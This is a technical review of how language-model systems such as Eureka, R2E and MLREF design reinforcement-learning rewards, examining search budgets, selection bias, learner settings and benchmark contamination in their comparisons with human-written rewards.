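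The rankings may be somewhat more stable than the table suggests. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise pushes a rank correlation towards zero. The range of discount factors is also wide. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so the agent can barely take distant food into account. Booth and colleagues also scored rewards differently from the language-model papers. They added up the score over all of training, so a reward that is slow to produce a good policy gets a low score. Eureka's final comparison takes the best score each run reaches, and rankings on that basis might agree more.

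Some rewards also did well in more than one set-up. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 beat the apparent best at 0.8 when agents were retrained with each at 0.8. For both PPO and A2C, the highest-scoring of the 107 rewards was the sparse one, which has no shaping.

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single small task, so their numbers can't be carried over to robot simulators. But they also found that the ranking of rewards can depend heavily on the learner, which matters for the baseline. This holds even for the 107 rewards written by people with training in the field that specified the task correctly in at least the easy layouts.

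The observation study by Booth and colleagues suggests that designers often discard a better reward than the one they submit. The study retrained agents on every reward that participants had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. On a stricter measure, which averaged results over all three algorithms, the share was 11 of 24 (46%).

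By definition, overfitting requires that the final reward was the better one in the participant's own set-up, and neither count shows this. Some participants may instead have picked the wrong reward. The effect on a baseline is similar, because in both cases the expert had already written a better reward than the one they submitted.

### Which side the learner's settings favour

Eureka used PPO settings that had already been tuned for the human-written rewards and did not adjust them for the generated ones. This gave the human-written rewards an advantage, which can be large. For instance, if a generated reward is ten times larger than the human-written one, a learning rate that suited the original may make training unstable.

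Eureka's search made up for some of this disadvantage. It trained policies on its candidate rewards with the same task-specific PPO settings, so a reward that did not suit those settings would have scored badly and been discarded. Both rewards therefore ended up suited to the settings, which the developers had tuned for the human-written reward and Eureka had used to select its own.

The human-written rewards probably still have some advantage, since a generated reward might do even better with PPO settings tuned for it. Measuring that advantage would require tuning PPO separately for each final reward. Until someone does, the fixed settings are a reason to think the Eureka comparison slightly understates how well the generated rewards perform.

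The comparison by Lee and colleagues does not have this safeguard for the human-written rewards. Both RDA and their version of Eureka selected rewards by training candidates with SAC, so the selected rewards suited SAC. The rewards shipped with the benchmark were used unchanged. If the benchmark designers had developed them with another algorithm, part of the gap may come from a poor match with SAC rather than from poor rewards. Booth and colleagues did not test SAC, but their results make such a mismatch plausible.

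A shipped reward can therefore be a strong baseline in one study and a weak one in another, even with the same code. A study that changes the learner should at least check that the human-written reward still performs about as well as it did with the original learner. If it does not, the study could report results for both learners or adjust the settings for the human-written reward before comparing.

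### Tuning the human-written reward automatically

A more direct way to strengthen the baseline is to have software tune a human-written reward. Researchers did this long before language models could write code, including in two 2019 papers by Chiang, Faust and colleagues on AutoRL (automated reinforcement learning). According to Ma and colleagues, these methods used evolutionary algorithms built for particular tasks and adjusted only the parameters of a reward template. A person chose the terms, such as distance to the goal, and the software searched for the best weight for each.

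Ma and colleagues present the fixed template as a limitation, and it is one for a system meant to design rewards from scratch, but it is useful for a baseline. Automatically tuning a human-written reward keeps the expert's ideas and replaces the arbitrary weights. If a generated reward beats the tuned one after both have had the same amount of search, it probably has better terms. If the tuned reward catches up, the original gap came mostly from tuning, which does not need a language model.

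It is hard to predict the result, because language models change rewards in several ways. Ma and colleagues print a revision of the reward for turning an object in the hand, in which the model made three kinds of edit:

- It raised a number that controls how sharply the rotation term responds to error, from 20 to 30.
- It replaced the raw distance between fingertip and object with a function that is largest when the distance is zero.
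- It added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

A weight-tuning program could have made the first edit but not the third, because the template would have had no term for spin. The second edit is less clear. The earlier version appears to have added the raw distance to the reward, which encourages the hand to stay away from the object. A tuner that allowed negative weights could have corrected the sign, but not the shape of the function.

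The large gain on Kettle, where the search started from the human-written reward, suggests that some shipped rewards could be much better. If experts' main weakness is in combining variables, as Ma and colleagues believe, a weight tuner targets that weakness. But their experiments do not separate the effect of new weights from that of new terms, because the model could change both.

The strongest version of this baseline would tune the learner along with the reward. Booth and colleagues suggest optimising the two together. They note that AutoRL methods usually choose a reward first and then keep it fixed while they optimise other choices, such as the design of the neural network. This order can miss the best combination if the best reward depends on the learner, as it did in their grid world. Their suggestion also applies to searches that use a language model, such as Eureka, which keeps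 the learner's settings fixed while it searches for a reward.

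## Did both sides get the same amount of search?

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues compared one human-written reward per task with the best of up to 400 generated rewards, 80 from each of five searches. Language to Rewards, the template-based system, had 80 candidates in total, generated in five batches of 16 with no revision.

This imbalance can raise the winning score in two ways. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is (selection bias). A search that tries more candidates is also more likely to find a reward that really is better. Training new policies under the winning reward removes the selection bias but leaves the real benefit of the search.

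### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a search tries n equally good rewards and trains one policy under each. Randomness in training gives each policy's score a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s. The scores then differ only by luck, so the reward that ranks first does so by luck too.

If luck follows a normal distribution, a single score has a 16% chance of landing more than s above μ. Among 16 scores, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^16, or 94%. More generally, let P(x) be the chance that one score falls below μ + xs. The highest of n scores falls below that level only if all of them do, which has probability P(x)^n. The average value of the highest score is therefore

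μ + c_n s, where c_n = ∫ x · n · P(x)^(n−1) · p(x) dx

and p is the density of the normal distribution. The table gives c_n for some relevant numbers of candidates. The last column assumes that every reward trains policies with a true average success rate of 50% and that s is 10 percentage points.

| Candidates, n | c_n | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 68% |
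| 32 | 2.07 | 71% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 74% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 80% |

In a search over 80 of these rewards, the best one would therefore appear to have a success rate of about 74% when its true success rate is 50%. These figures show only the rough size of the effect, because success rates cannot exceed 100% and the candidates in later rounds are not independent, since they are revisions of earlier winners.

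In a real search, the rewards also differ in quality. If their true averages have a standard deviation of q, the scores have a standard deviation of √(q² + s²), and the winner scores c_n√(q² + s²) above the average candidate. On average, only a fraction q²/(q² + s²) of that lead comes from a higher true average.

Suppose q and s are both 10 points and the average candidate succeeds 40% of the time. The top scorer among 80 candidates reaches about 74% in the search and about 57% when retrained. If the human-written reward reaches 50%, the generated reward wins by 7 points, although a typical generated reward is 10 points worse than the human-written one. The 7-point win is real, since retraining removed the luck, but it comes from choosing among 80 candidates.

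### What Eureka's retraining corrects

Ma and colleagues removed most of the selection bias by retraining the winning reward five times. Some may remain, depending on when they picked the best of the five searches.

The paper describes the searches as random restarts that help find better maxima, and says that nearly all its experiments report the maximum over restarts. This could describe either of two procedures. If the researchers picked the winner by its score during the search and then retrained it, that choice doesn't bias the final result. If they retrained the winners of all five searches and reported the highest average, some selection bias remains. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, an average of five runs has a standard deviation of s/√5, or 0.45s, so the best of five such averages would be about 0.52s too high if the five rewards were equally good. With s at 10 points,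 that is about 5 points, which could change the result on a close task but could not explain a gap like the one on Kettle.

Scoring each run by the highest of ten checkpoints may also bias the comparison slightly towards the generated rewards, because this rule helps most where performance fluctuates during training. On the bimanual tasks, Ma and colleagues observed that the average training curve was less smooth for the generated rewards than for the human-written ones. They suspect this is because the learner's settings were tuned for the human-written rewards.

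In a later study, *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that builds rewards as weighted sums of reusable terms. When they removed parts of the system, it often found rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but it may not be the only cause, because training lasted 3,000 epochs (cycles of collecting experience and updating the policy) during the search and 20,000 in the final test. A reward that brings fast early progress can score best in a short run and then fall behind in a longer one.

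### What it means to search on the final score

Eureka's supervised search selects rewards by the benchmark score, F, and the final comparison uses the same F, with the same task, simulator and learner. New random seeds protect against lucky runs, but they do not test whether the reward would also work with another learner.

Many later systems do the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists the benchmark score as the search signal for Eureka and six other systems, including DrEureka, R* and REvolve. It lists none for Text2Reward or CARD, which is meant to make the search more efficient.

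The formal problem that Ma and colleagues set out permits this use of F. The designer cannot optimise F directly but can submit policies and receive their scores. The benchmarks supply F along with the human-written rewards, so the human designers could also have scored every version they tried. But they probably could not have tried as many versions. The participants Booth and colleagues watched tried only about four in an hour.

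The result depends on having F. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks have no such score. For these tasks, someone must write a reliable automatic test of success, or use human feedback instead, before a search like Eureka's can begin.

### How the number of candidates changes the result

Chang and colleagues measured how the search budget affects the result by varying the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round in R2E. They then retrained each winning reward with five seeds. The table compares the results with those for the human-written reward on two tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot runs forward, and in AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object.

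| Reward | Rounds × candidates per round | Total candidates | Ant | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | – | 1 | 6.33 | 11.37 |
| Generated | 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 |
| Generated | 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 |
| Generated | 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 |
| Generated | 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 |
| Generated | 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 |
| Generated | 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.07 |
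| Generated | 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 |

On Ant, the result depends on the search budget. The generated reward clearly loses after one round of 16 candidates and clearly wins after five rounds. With 40 candidates in total, it leads by only 0.24, while the standard deviation across seeds is 1.11. On AllegroHand, the generated reward wins after one round, so a long search can't explain its advantage there, although that reward was still the best of 16 candidates.

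Because Chang and colleagues retrained the winners, the rising scores are mostly a real effect of searching. Their standard deviations cover different training seeds under one reward, not repeated searches, so small differences between neighbouring rows may come from one search being luckier than another.

### How later studies set their budgets

Later studies usually give competing language-model systems equal budgets but still enter the human-written reward as a single candidate. Chang and colleagues chose 80 candidates for R2E to match the other systems they tested. In *RDA* (2026), Lee and colleagues matched the task instructions, the model and the budget. These choices make comparisons between the language-model systems fairer, but not comparisons with the human-written reward.

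Budgets that look equal can also differ from those in the original study. Liu and colleagues gave Eureka one search of five rounds with 16 candidates each, or 80 candidates in total, and called this its original configuration. In the original study, Ma and colleagues ran five such searches per task, or 400 candidates in total, and reported the best.

Liu and colleagues ran their system, MLREF, three times on each task and kept the reward from the best run. Each run had nine rounds of three candidates, so the three runs produced 81 candidates in total. They gave RF-Agent, a system that explores rewards as branches of a tree, 80 candidates. Keeping the best of three runs was fair because the total of 81 covers all three, and because they retrained the final reward with five new seeds.

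MLREF had the highest average score on both groups of tasks. On the ten bimanual tasks, its average success rate was 71%, against 66% for Eureka and 65% for RF-Agent, but it came first on only two tasks. On the seven Isaac Gym tasks, its average human-normalised score was 3.29, against 2.14 for Eureka and 2.63 for RF-Agent. Choosing the best of three runs still did not guarantee a reliable reward. On ShadowHand, where a five-fingered hand turns an object, MLREF scored 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, against 17.11 with a standard deviation of 2.17 for Eureka.

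The 3.29 does not reliably measure the margin over experts, because Liu and colleagues took the scores of the human-written and sparse rewards from the RF-Agent paper instead of training policies under those rewards. Scores vary widely between set-ups. On Ant, Eureka scored 12.35 in the study by Liu and colleagues but 6.59 in the one by Chang and colleagues. The two studies used different language models, which may explain part of the gap, but differences in training could also explain much of it. A fair comparison would require training a policy under the human-written reward for the same 20,000 epochs on the same code.

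### Controls that would isolate the model's contribution

When a searched reward beats one that had no comparable search, the advantage could come from the language model, the search or both. The table lists experiments that would help separate these causes, along with the closest ones researchers have run. It covers the studies of Eureka, RDA, R2E, MLREF and ARBO. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) presents ARBO, in which a language-model agent reads the full record of earlier candidates and decides what to try next.

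| Control | Question it answers | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the same model, without revision | Does revising rewards help more than making more attempts? | Ma and colleagues, with 32 candidates |
| Evolutionary search without a language model | Does the model propose better changes than random edits? | None in these studies |
| Automatic weight tuning of the human-written reward | Did the generated reward win through better terms or better weights? | Ma and colleagues, starting from human-written rewards, but with a model making the changes |
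| Sparse reward with as many training steps as the whole search | Would the extra training have been enough? | Sparse baselines with ordinary training budgets |
| Same search with a weaker model | How much does the choice of model matter? | Ma and colleagues with GPT-3.5; Liu and colleagues with GPT-4o |

**Independent draws.** Revision did better than independent draws in the 32-candidate test described earlier, but that test covered only two of Eureka's five rounds. Testing the full search would require comparing it with a single round of 80 candidates. The calculation above suggests that independent draws would be unlikely to catch up, because going from 32 to 80 raises c_n only from 2.07 to 2.43. But this assumes that reward quality is normally distributed. If most candidates fail completely and a few work very well, extra draws could help much more.

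Revision can also rescue a search that starts badly. Chang and colleagues describe LiftUnderarm, a task in which two robot hands lift a pot. Every reward in R2E's first round scored zero, but later rounds produced rewards that worked. This is one selected example, and they did not test whether a larger first round would also have produced a working reward.

Researchers searched for reward functions without a language model long before Eureka. Li and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Niekum, Barto and Spector that changed reward expressions directly using genetic programming, which makes random edits to a population of small programs and keeps those that score best. Ma and colleagues group this study with the AutoRL work that tuned only the parameters of a template, but its title, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, fits Li and colleagues' description better.

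A fair test would give genetic programming the same variables, score and number of policy-training runs as the language model. Most random edits to a long robot-arm reward would probably be useless, so the language model may well do much better. But without the test, we don't know how much of the language model's advantage comes from its knowledge of the task.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other systems that use language models, giving every system the same number of candidates. ARBO's average success rate on ten bimanual tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the other systems. This indicates that how a system uses its candidates matters, as well as how many it has.

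They also found that a search can waste most of its budget. In a tree search over seven bimanual tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Each of those candidates could have become the best reward, but the model didn't use their results to write later ones.

In the experiment closest to tuning the human-written reward, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from that reward. They first removed unnecessary variables from it and separated its terms, so that they could show the model how each term changed during training.

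Eureka keeps the best reward found so far, so a search that starts from the human-written reward cannot end with a lower search score than that reward. Such a search also beat ordinary Eureka, which the method did not guarantee. Some of Eureka's lead over the experts on these tasks may therefore be due to the experts' rewards not having had a search of their own.

A small numerical change might sometimes be enough to fix a reward, and the Kettle reward is a possible example. Its term for bringing the spout to the bucket switches on only when, for each hand, the distances from the five fingertips to the handle add up to less than 0.7. In the training log, the average total for the left hand was below 0.7 at only one of ten checkpoints, so the term was probably off most of the time. A program that could raise this threshold might have fixed the problem without a language model, though nobody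 appears to have tried.

There is also some evidence that language models benefit from help with weights. MLREF combines weights proposed by the model with a statistical measure of how closely each term's value follows performance during training. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which the model alone chose the weights. Its scores on three tasks averaged 64% of the full system's. Most of the drop came from stacking blocks, where success fell from 31% to 4%, while the score on Ant was still 94% of the full system's. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* tunes the numbers in rewards written by a language model with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing numbers when only a few trials are practical. Some of the gains reported for such systems may therefore come from ordinary numerical tuning, which could be applied to human-written rewards too.

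In the Eureka study, the sparse reward got five ordinary runs, while the search used up to 400. An equal-training control would give the sparse reward as many training steps as the whole search, either in much longer runs or in many restarts. MLREF's search used 81 runs of 3,000 epochs, a total of 243,000 epochs, which is enough for 12 final training runs of 20,000 epochs.

Longer training would help little if the agent never reaches the goal by chance, but it could close much of the gap on easier tasks. This control matters most to someone who needs only one good policy. Others can reuse the reward that the search produces without repeating the search.

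Liu and colleagues also replaced MLREF's language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older and weaker GPT-4o and kept the search the same. Success at taking the cap off a bottle fell from 99% to 4%, so the search budget alone cannot explain MLREF's result on that task. The choice of model mattered much less on Ant, where the score fell from 12.47 to 10.77. GPT-3.5 also did fairly well in the original Eureka study, so the importance of the model seems to depend on both the task and the search method.

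None of these controls gives experts as many attempts as the language model. Researchers could give experienced designers 80 policy-training runs and the same feedback after each round, with the learner settings unchanged. They could then train new policies on the best reward from each side, using new seeds. The designers would need much more than an hour, but the result would show whether the model writes better rewards than an expert or mainly tries more of them.

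## Had the model already seen the benchmark's reward code?

Even with equal search for experts and the language model, the comparison would be unfair if the model's training data included the experts' rewards. Most benchmark rewards are public Python files, and language models train on huge amounts of public code. A model that reproduces a good memorized reward is useful to someone who needs that reward, but this is weak evidence that it could write one for a new task that has no existing reward.

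### How the answer can reach the model

The table lists four ways a model can learn about a human-written reward. A model's cut-off is the date its training data ends.

| Route | What reaches the model | Example | Does a cut-off before the benchmark's release rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact code in the training data | The benchmark's own reward function | Isaac Gym's rewards, for a model trained after their release | Yes |
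| Older relatives in the training data | Rewards for similar tasks | The Ant and Humanoid tasks in OpenAI's Gym library, which dates from 2016 | No |
| Prompt leakage | Variables or scoring code that hint at the reward | The observation code in Eureka's prompt | No |
| Examples given on purpose | Rewards written by experts for related tasks | Text2Reward's few-shot setting | No |

Older rewards for similar tasks are the hardest of these to judge. A model trained on a few published rewards for running robots has been exposed to a formula that works for most such robots, which is to reward forward speed and penalize effort. Human experts know this formula too, and most of those surveyed by Booth and colleagues had also borrowed from existing rewards. The model's exposure is therefore not an unfair advantage if the claim is that it can do an expert's job, but it matters more if the claim is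 that the model worked out the reward from a task description.

### Eureka's cut-off argument

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have picked up much about their tasks from the internet, because both benchmarks came out around or after the model's cut-off of September 2021.

The argument is strong for Bi-DexHands, the source of the 20 bimanual tasks, because it dates from 2022, after the cut-off. It is weaker for Isaac Gym, whose paper dates from August 2021, a month before the cut-off. A month leaves little time for copies and discussions of the code to spread, so GPT-4's training data probably contained less about Isaac Gym than about older libraries. But a benchmark's code can become public before or after its paper, and the dates don't rule out that the training data included the reward functions themselves.

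A model's training data can also include material from after its stated cut-off. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) says that most of the pre-training data ends in September 2021, but that the training data includes a small amount of more recent material. That material probably did not include reward code for robot hands, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

The cut-off argument does not cover older versions of the same tasks. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the Isaac Gym tasks have been widely used in research, even if GPT-4 never saw the Isaac Gym versions. A generated reward might therefore differ only superficially from an existing one. Their extra test used the Humanoid task from the 2016 Gym library, which predates the cut-off, so GPT-4 could well have seen the official reward in training. Eureka's win in that test still supports the claim that the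 method works in another simulator.

If contamination had driven Eureka's results, the generated rewards should have done best on the tasks GPT-4 was most likely to know. They did do better against the experts' rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks than on the bimanual ones, but the bimanual tasks are also much harder, so the gap is poor evidence of contamination. A more useful check is to exclude the nine tasks GPT-4 may have seen. On the tasks released after the cut-off, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' 75% of the time, which is still a strong result.

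The cut-off argument works only for GPT-4, not for newer models tested on the same tasks. Chang and colleagues tested R2E with Qwen3-Max, and Liu and colleagues tested MLREF with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both on tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands. Both models came out years after those benchmarks. Meta-World dates from 2019, so even the original GPT-4's training data could have included its reward code.

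Newer models may also have been trained on the results of earlier searches. Ma and colleagues printed several of Eureka's best rewards in their appendix, including the much-improved Kettle reward next to the human-written original, and promised to release all their prompts, environments and generated rewards. A later model that reproduced one of these rewards could beat the expert's on its first attempt without designing anything.

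Seeing the reward code does not guarantee success, though. GPT-4o is also newer than Bi-DexHands, yet MLREF almost always failed to take the cap off a bottle when Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write its rewards.

### What the prompt gives away

Eureka's script leaves the human-written reward out of the code it shows to the model. But the benchmark's designers wrote the rest of the code with that reward in mind, and some of it shows. The Isaac Gym Humanoid task is a clear example. At each step, its observation code computes

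potential = −d / Δt

where d is the distance from the robot's torso to a target and Δt is the length of the step. The code also keeps the potential from the step before. The difference between the two is

potential − previous potential = (d_previous − d_now) / Δt

which is the speed at which the robot approaches the target. Neither potential is part of the observation that the policy receives, so both are presumably there for the reward. Their difference is also the benchmark score for this task, apart from a constant factor.

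The same code computes two directions, `up_vec` and `heading_vec`, and two numbers that measure how upright the robot is and how directly it faces the target. The main term of the human-written reward in the public Isaac Gym code is progress, measured as the difference between the potentials. The reward adds bonuses for staying upright, facing the target and not having fallen, and subtracts penalties for effort and for pushing joints to their limits. The prompt therefore contains nearly all of the main term and the measurements behind two of the bonuses, but not the weights or the penalties.

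GPT-4 may not have used these hints. Ma and colleagues print two successive Humanoid rewards from one search, and neither uses the potentials. The first takes the forward speed directly from the robot's velocity and adds a term for torso height, and the second adds a penalty for effort. The task did not call for that penalty, since the benchmark score counts only progress, but it is common in published rewards for running robots. GPT-4 may have learned to include it from older rewards of this kind, or it may have reasoned that wasted effort slows a runner down. We can't tell which from the code alone.

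In the experiment where a person's comments replaced the automatic feedback, GPT-4's first reward function declares 16 inputs, including `up_weight`, `heading_weight`, `termination_height` and `death_cost`. Twelve of the 16 names appear in neither the observation code nor the printed prompts, and the function never uses eight of the inputs. A designer starting from scratch would have no reason to declare inputs it doesn't need. The names correspond to the weights and penalties in the human-written reward, so the list almost certainly comes from that reward's code.

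GPT-4 could have remembered the list, but the list more likely came from the prompt. The printed prompt specifies a function that returns the reward and a dictionary of its terms. The functions in this experiment return the reward and a signal to reset the episode, so the researchers apparently used a different prompt, which may have contained the original function's first line. That would be prompt leakage rather than contamination. Either way, the problem affects this one experiment, not the comparison on 29 tasks.

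Prompts in later studies often contain more information. RDA's prompt includes the code of the success test. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, four of the six published systems receive the environment's full source code except the human-written reward, and the other two receive a Python summary of the environment.

That study also tested whether including the source code helps existing systems. It used nine tasks, six from Meta-World and three from Gymnasium's MuJoCo suite, with five searches for each combination. Including the code had no clear benefit. This may be because the code contains no valuable hints about the reward, or because Claude Opus 5, the model that wrote the rewards, had already learned these public benchmarks in training, so the code added nothing new.

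The absence of an effect could therefore mean either that the prompts were harmless or that contamination was heavy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists possible leakage of task information among its limitations, and it did not vary the model that wrote the rewards. Repeating the test on a benchmark newer than the model would help, because the model could not have memorized the code.

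### What copying could explain

If a model had memorised the human-written reward perfectly, training policies with its copy would repeat the baseline and give the same score on average. Copying that reward can therefore explain why a generated reward matches the expert's, but not why it does better after retraining with new seeds. A model could still beat the baseline by copying a better reward, such as one published from an earlier search.

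Eureka's experiment that started from human-written rewards shows that copying followed by search can explain both results. Beating the expert is therefore evidence that the search can improve a reward, but not that the model could have written the original on its own.

The same experiment is also some of the best evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised those rewards. Starting Eureka from the real expert reward helped every time, but it should have made little difference if GPT-4 had already been working from a remembered copy. Eureka's first-round results were also weak, and a model that could recite the expert rewards should have matched the experts in that round.

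GPT-4 could still have partly remembered the reward code, for instance which variables an expert would use but not how to weight them. The starting-point experiment also covered only some of the bimanual tasks, where the cut-off argument was already strong.

For newer models, evidence of this kind is only scattered. In the budget experiment by Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max's best reward for Ant after one round performed clearly worse than the human-written one. Ant is one of the best-known tasks in the field, but if the model had memorised its Isaac Gym reward, it apparently did not reproduce it. On AllegroHand, a first-round reward already beat the human-written one, which copying can't explain. Each result comes from a single search.

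### How similar the rewards are

A more direct approach is to compare the rewards themselves, as Ma and colleagues did for the nine Isaac Gym tasks. They trained a policy under each generated reward, computed both that reward and the human-written one at every training step, and calculated the correlation between the two. Most of the correlations were weak, and a few were negative, including those for a reward for turning an object in the hand (−0.26) and one for opening a drawer (−0.30). The researchers conclude that Eureka finds new rewards.

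The reward for turning an object is hard to explain as a copy, because it contains an odd mistake that an expert's published code is unlikely to include. The code describes each orientation with four numbers. It multiplies each of the object's numbers by the matching number for the goal and adds the products to get d, which is 1 or −1 if the orientations match and 0 if they are half a turn apart. The reward uses the smaller of d and 1 − d as its measure of error, so an object half a turn from the goal has the same error, 0, as a perfect match with d = 1. A perfect match with d = −1 has the lowest error, −1, which is probably why the reward still worked.

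The correlations between the model's rewards and the experts' were lower on tasks that have more variables and, according to the figure's caption, are less common in the research literature. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' difficulty, but contamination would produce the same pattern, because a model would follow the expert's reward most closely on the tasks it had read the most about. Simple tasks also offer few variables to build a reward from, so two people working independently would probably write similar rewards for them. Separating these explanations would require testing simple tasks that are rarely studied or complex tasks that are widely studied.

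A low correlation is also weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward can change its value at each step so much that the new reward correlates only weakly with the original, even though both have the same optimal policies.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a measure that avoids this problem. EPIC distance first removes the effect of any potential-based shaping from both rewards, then computes the correlation ρ (rho) between them over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

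D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The study measured the distance between each round's best reward and the human-written one, using 1,024 steps from a policy that already performed the task well. The distance is 0 for rewards that lead to the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. The study covered four systems, with ten searches per task. The last column of the table converts the distances to correlations with ρ = 1 − 2D², which is approximate because the distances are averages.

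| Rewards compared with the human-written one | EPIC distance | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: Eureka, RDA and CARD | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Meta-World: a system designed for the racing game Gran Turismo | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Meta-World: random rewards | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| MuJoCo: all four systems | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| MuJoCo: random rewards | 0.74 | −0.10 |

From the first round, the generated rewards are much closer to the human-written ones than random rewards are. On Meta-World, the average distance between generated and human-written rewards then rose slightly for every system over the five rounds. Across 40 combinations of system and task, it fell significantly in one and rose in ten. One would expect this if the model began with a remembered reward and the search then moved away from it.

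We would also expect this agreement if the model had never seen Meta-World's reward code. The sampled steps come from a successful policy, in which the arm reaches the object, grasps it and moves it to the goal. Almost any sensible reward increases over that sequence, so sensible rewards will agree with each other. Random rewards are too easy a comparison. A better one would be rewards written by people who had never seen Meta-World's code, because the distance between their rewards and the official ones would show how much agreement arises without copying.

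The MuJoCo results are evidence against word-for-word recall. The official rewards for these tasks are short and famous, and if the model had reproduced them, the distance between its rewards and the official ones would be close to 0, not 0.3 or more. However, the prompt does not ask for the official reward, so the model might have memorized it and still written a different one.

Among the rewards that these searches kept, similarity to the expert's reward also had almost no connection with performance. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo, although it ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 on individual tasks. Copying the expert more closely is therefore unlikely to explain why some rewards did better than others. But all of the Meta-World rewards were fairly close to the official ones, so the result doesn't show how the systems would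 do without whatever knowledge produced that closeness.

One of the two studies found weak correlations and the other found strong ones. Contamination could explain this difference if GPT-4 had seen little of Isaac Gym and Claude Opus 5 had seen a great deal of Meta-World. The differences in method could also explain it, since the studies used different tasks, models, samples of steps and measures, and EPIC is the only measure that removes shaping.

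### Tests that look for memory directly

Similarity between a model's reward and the benchmark's doesn't establish whether the model had already seen the benchmark's code. The model could have written a similar reward independently, or memorized the benchmark's reward and still produced a different one. Researchers who study mathematics and coding benchmarks have developed more direct tests.

The simplest test for memorization is a completion probe, which gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in several mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how often two models completed the problems exactly.

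| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME rows are the most convincing, because they compare problems from the same competition one year apart. Qwen could complete some of the older problems but none of the newer ones, so a general skill at guessing how such problems end can't explain its success on the older ones.

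Contamination also changed a conclusion about a training method. Earlier studies had found that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards, and Wu and colleagues reproduced this. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and on these only correct rewards produced reliable gains. Random rewards had seemed to work largely because they helped the model retrieve answers it already knew. A reward search could mislead in the same way if its feedback mainly helps a model recall published code.

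Much reward code is predictable, so a model might complete it correctly without having seen it. A robot-arm reward that computes the distance to an object, for example, will almost certainly use that distance later. Even with the new AIME problems, Qwen completed 16.7% and Llama 10% when given the first 80% of the text. A completion probe for reward code should therefore target details that a model is unlikely to guess. In the human-written Kettle reward, the term with the 0.7 threshold gives 0.5 minus twice the distance between spout and bucket. A model that supplied these numbers from the preceding lines would probably have seen the file. A model whose training ended before the benchmark was released could serve as a control.

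Another test is to rename the variables. If a model writes much worse rewards when `potentials` becomes `quantity_3`, it was relying on the name. But names also carry meaning, and a human expert would struggle with `quantity_3` too. A fairer test would replace the names with unfamiliar but meaningful synonyms.

Researchers can also alter the task so that the published reward no longer fits, for example by requiring the humanoid to run backwards or keep its torso low. A model that still rewards forward speed or an upright posture is probably reproducing a reward it remembers. Eureka accidentally included such a test, because the descriptions of at least two door tasks state the opposite of what the benchmark scores. First-round rewards that matched the scoring rather than the description would be evidence of memory, but only weak evidence, because the description also contains the task's name,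 such as DoorCloseInward, from which the model could infer the scored goal.

All of these tests can miss indirect exposure. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item, or contain the key to solving it, in different words. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming-contest site CodeForces. They searched only 1% of the pre-training data, so the true CodeForces figure may be higher.

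Standard filters removed few of these equivalents. The best single method caught 6.5% of the CodeForces equivalents, and all methods together caught 0.57% of the MBPP ones. Developers have even less reason to filter out robot rewards, because they rarely report scores on robot benchmarks.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on reworded equivalents of half of the MBPP problems. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points on that half and by 7 points on the other half. In most of their experiments, such gains did not extend to related benchmarks. Training on texts that were similar only in topic did not raise scores.

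If the same is true of reward code, a model trained on code that closely resembles a few bimanual rewards could do better on the whole benchmark without being able to reproduce any of it. Searching the training data would be the best way to find out, but that requires a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. Someone could run a reward search with Olmo 3 and check its training data for each benchmark's rewards and rewritten versions of them.

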